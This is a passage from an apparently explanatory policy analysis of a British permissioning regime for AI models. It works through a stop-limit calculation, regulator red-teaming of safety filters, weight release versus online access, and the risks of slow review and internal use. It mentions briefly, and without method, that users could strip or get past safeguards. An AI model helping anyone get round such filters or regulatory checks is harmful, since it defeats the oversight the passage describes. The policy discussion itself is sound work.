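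With permissioning, the developer would have to show the regulator both results and explain why the safeguards would continue to work. The stop limit would need a margin, as it did for shale gas, because users may find better ways to use the model after release. If officials considered an increase of 25 points intolerable and expected later improvements to add up to 15, they would set the limit at 10:

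25 − 15 = 10 percentage points

The protected version is below this limit, but the regulator could still refuse permission if its own experts defeated the filters within a few days. It could also require the cheap extra filter under the general duty. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the regulator should judge the model by the original 30 points, because users could remove the safeguards. If the model were available only online, the limit could also apply after release, and the developer would have to suspend access if users got past the filters.

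This arrangement gives the most protection of the three, but depends most on the regulator. Reviews as slow as those of the Building Safety Regulator would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and a reviewer without enough expertise might approve a bad case. The developer might also use the unprotected version internally while it waited, so the regulator would need an earlier checkpoint, perhaps before training or internal use. If Britain refused permission while other countries allowed the release, the model would stay off the British market, but an attacker could still use it from abroad.
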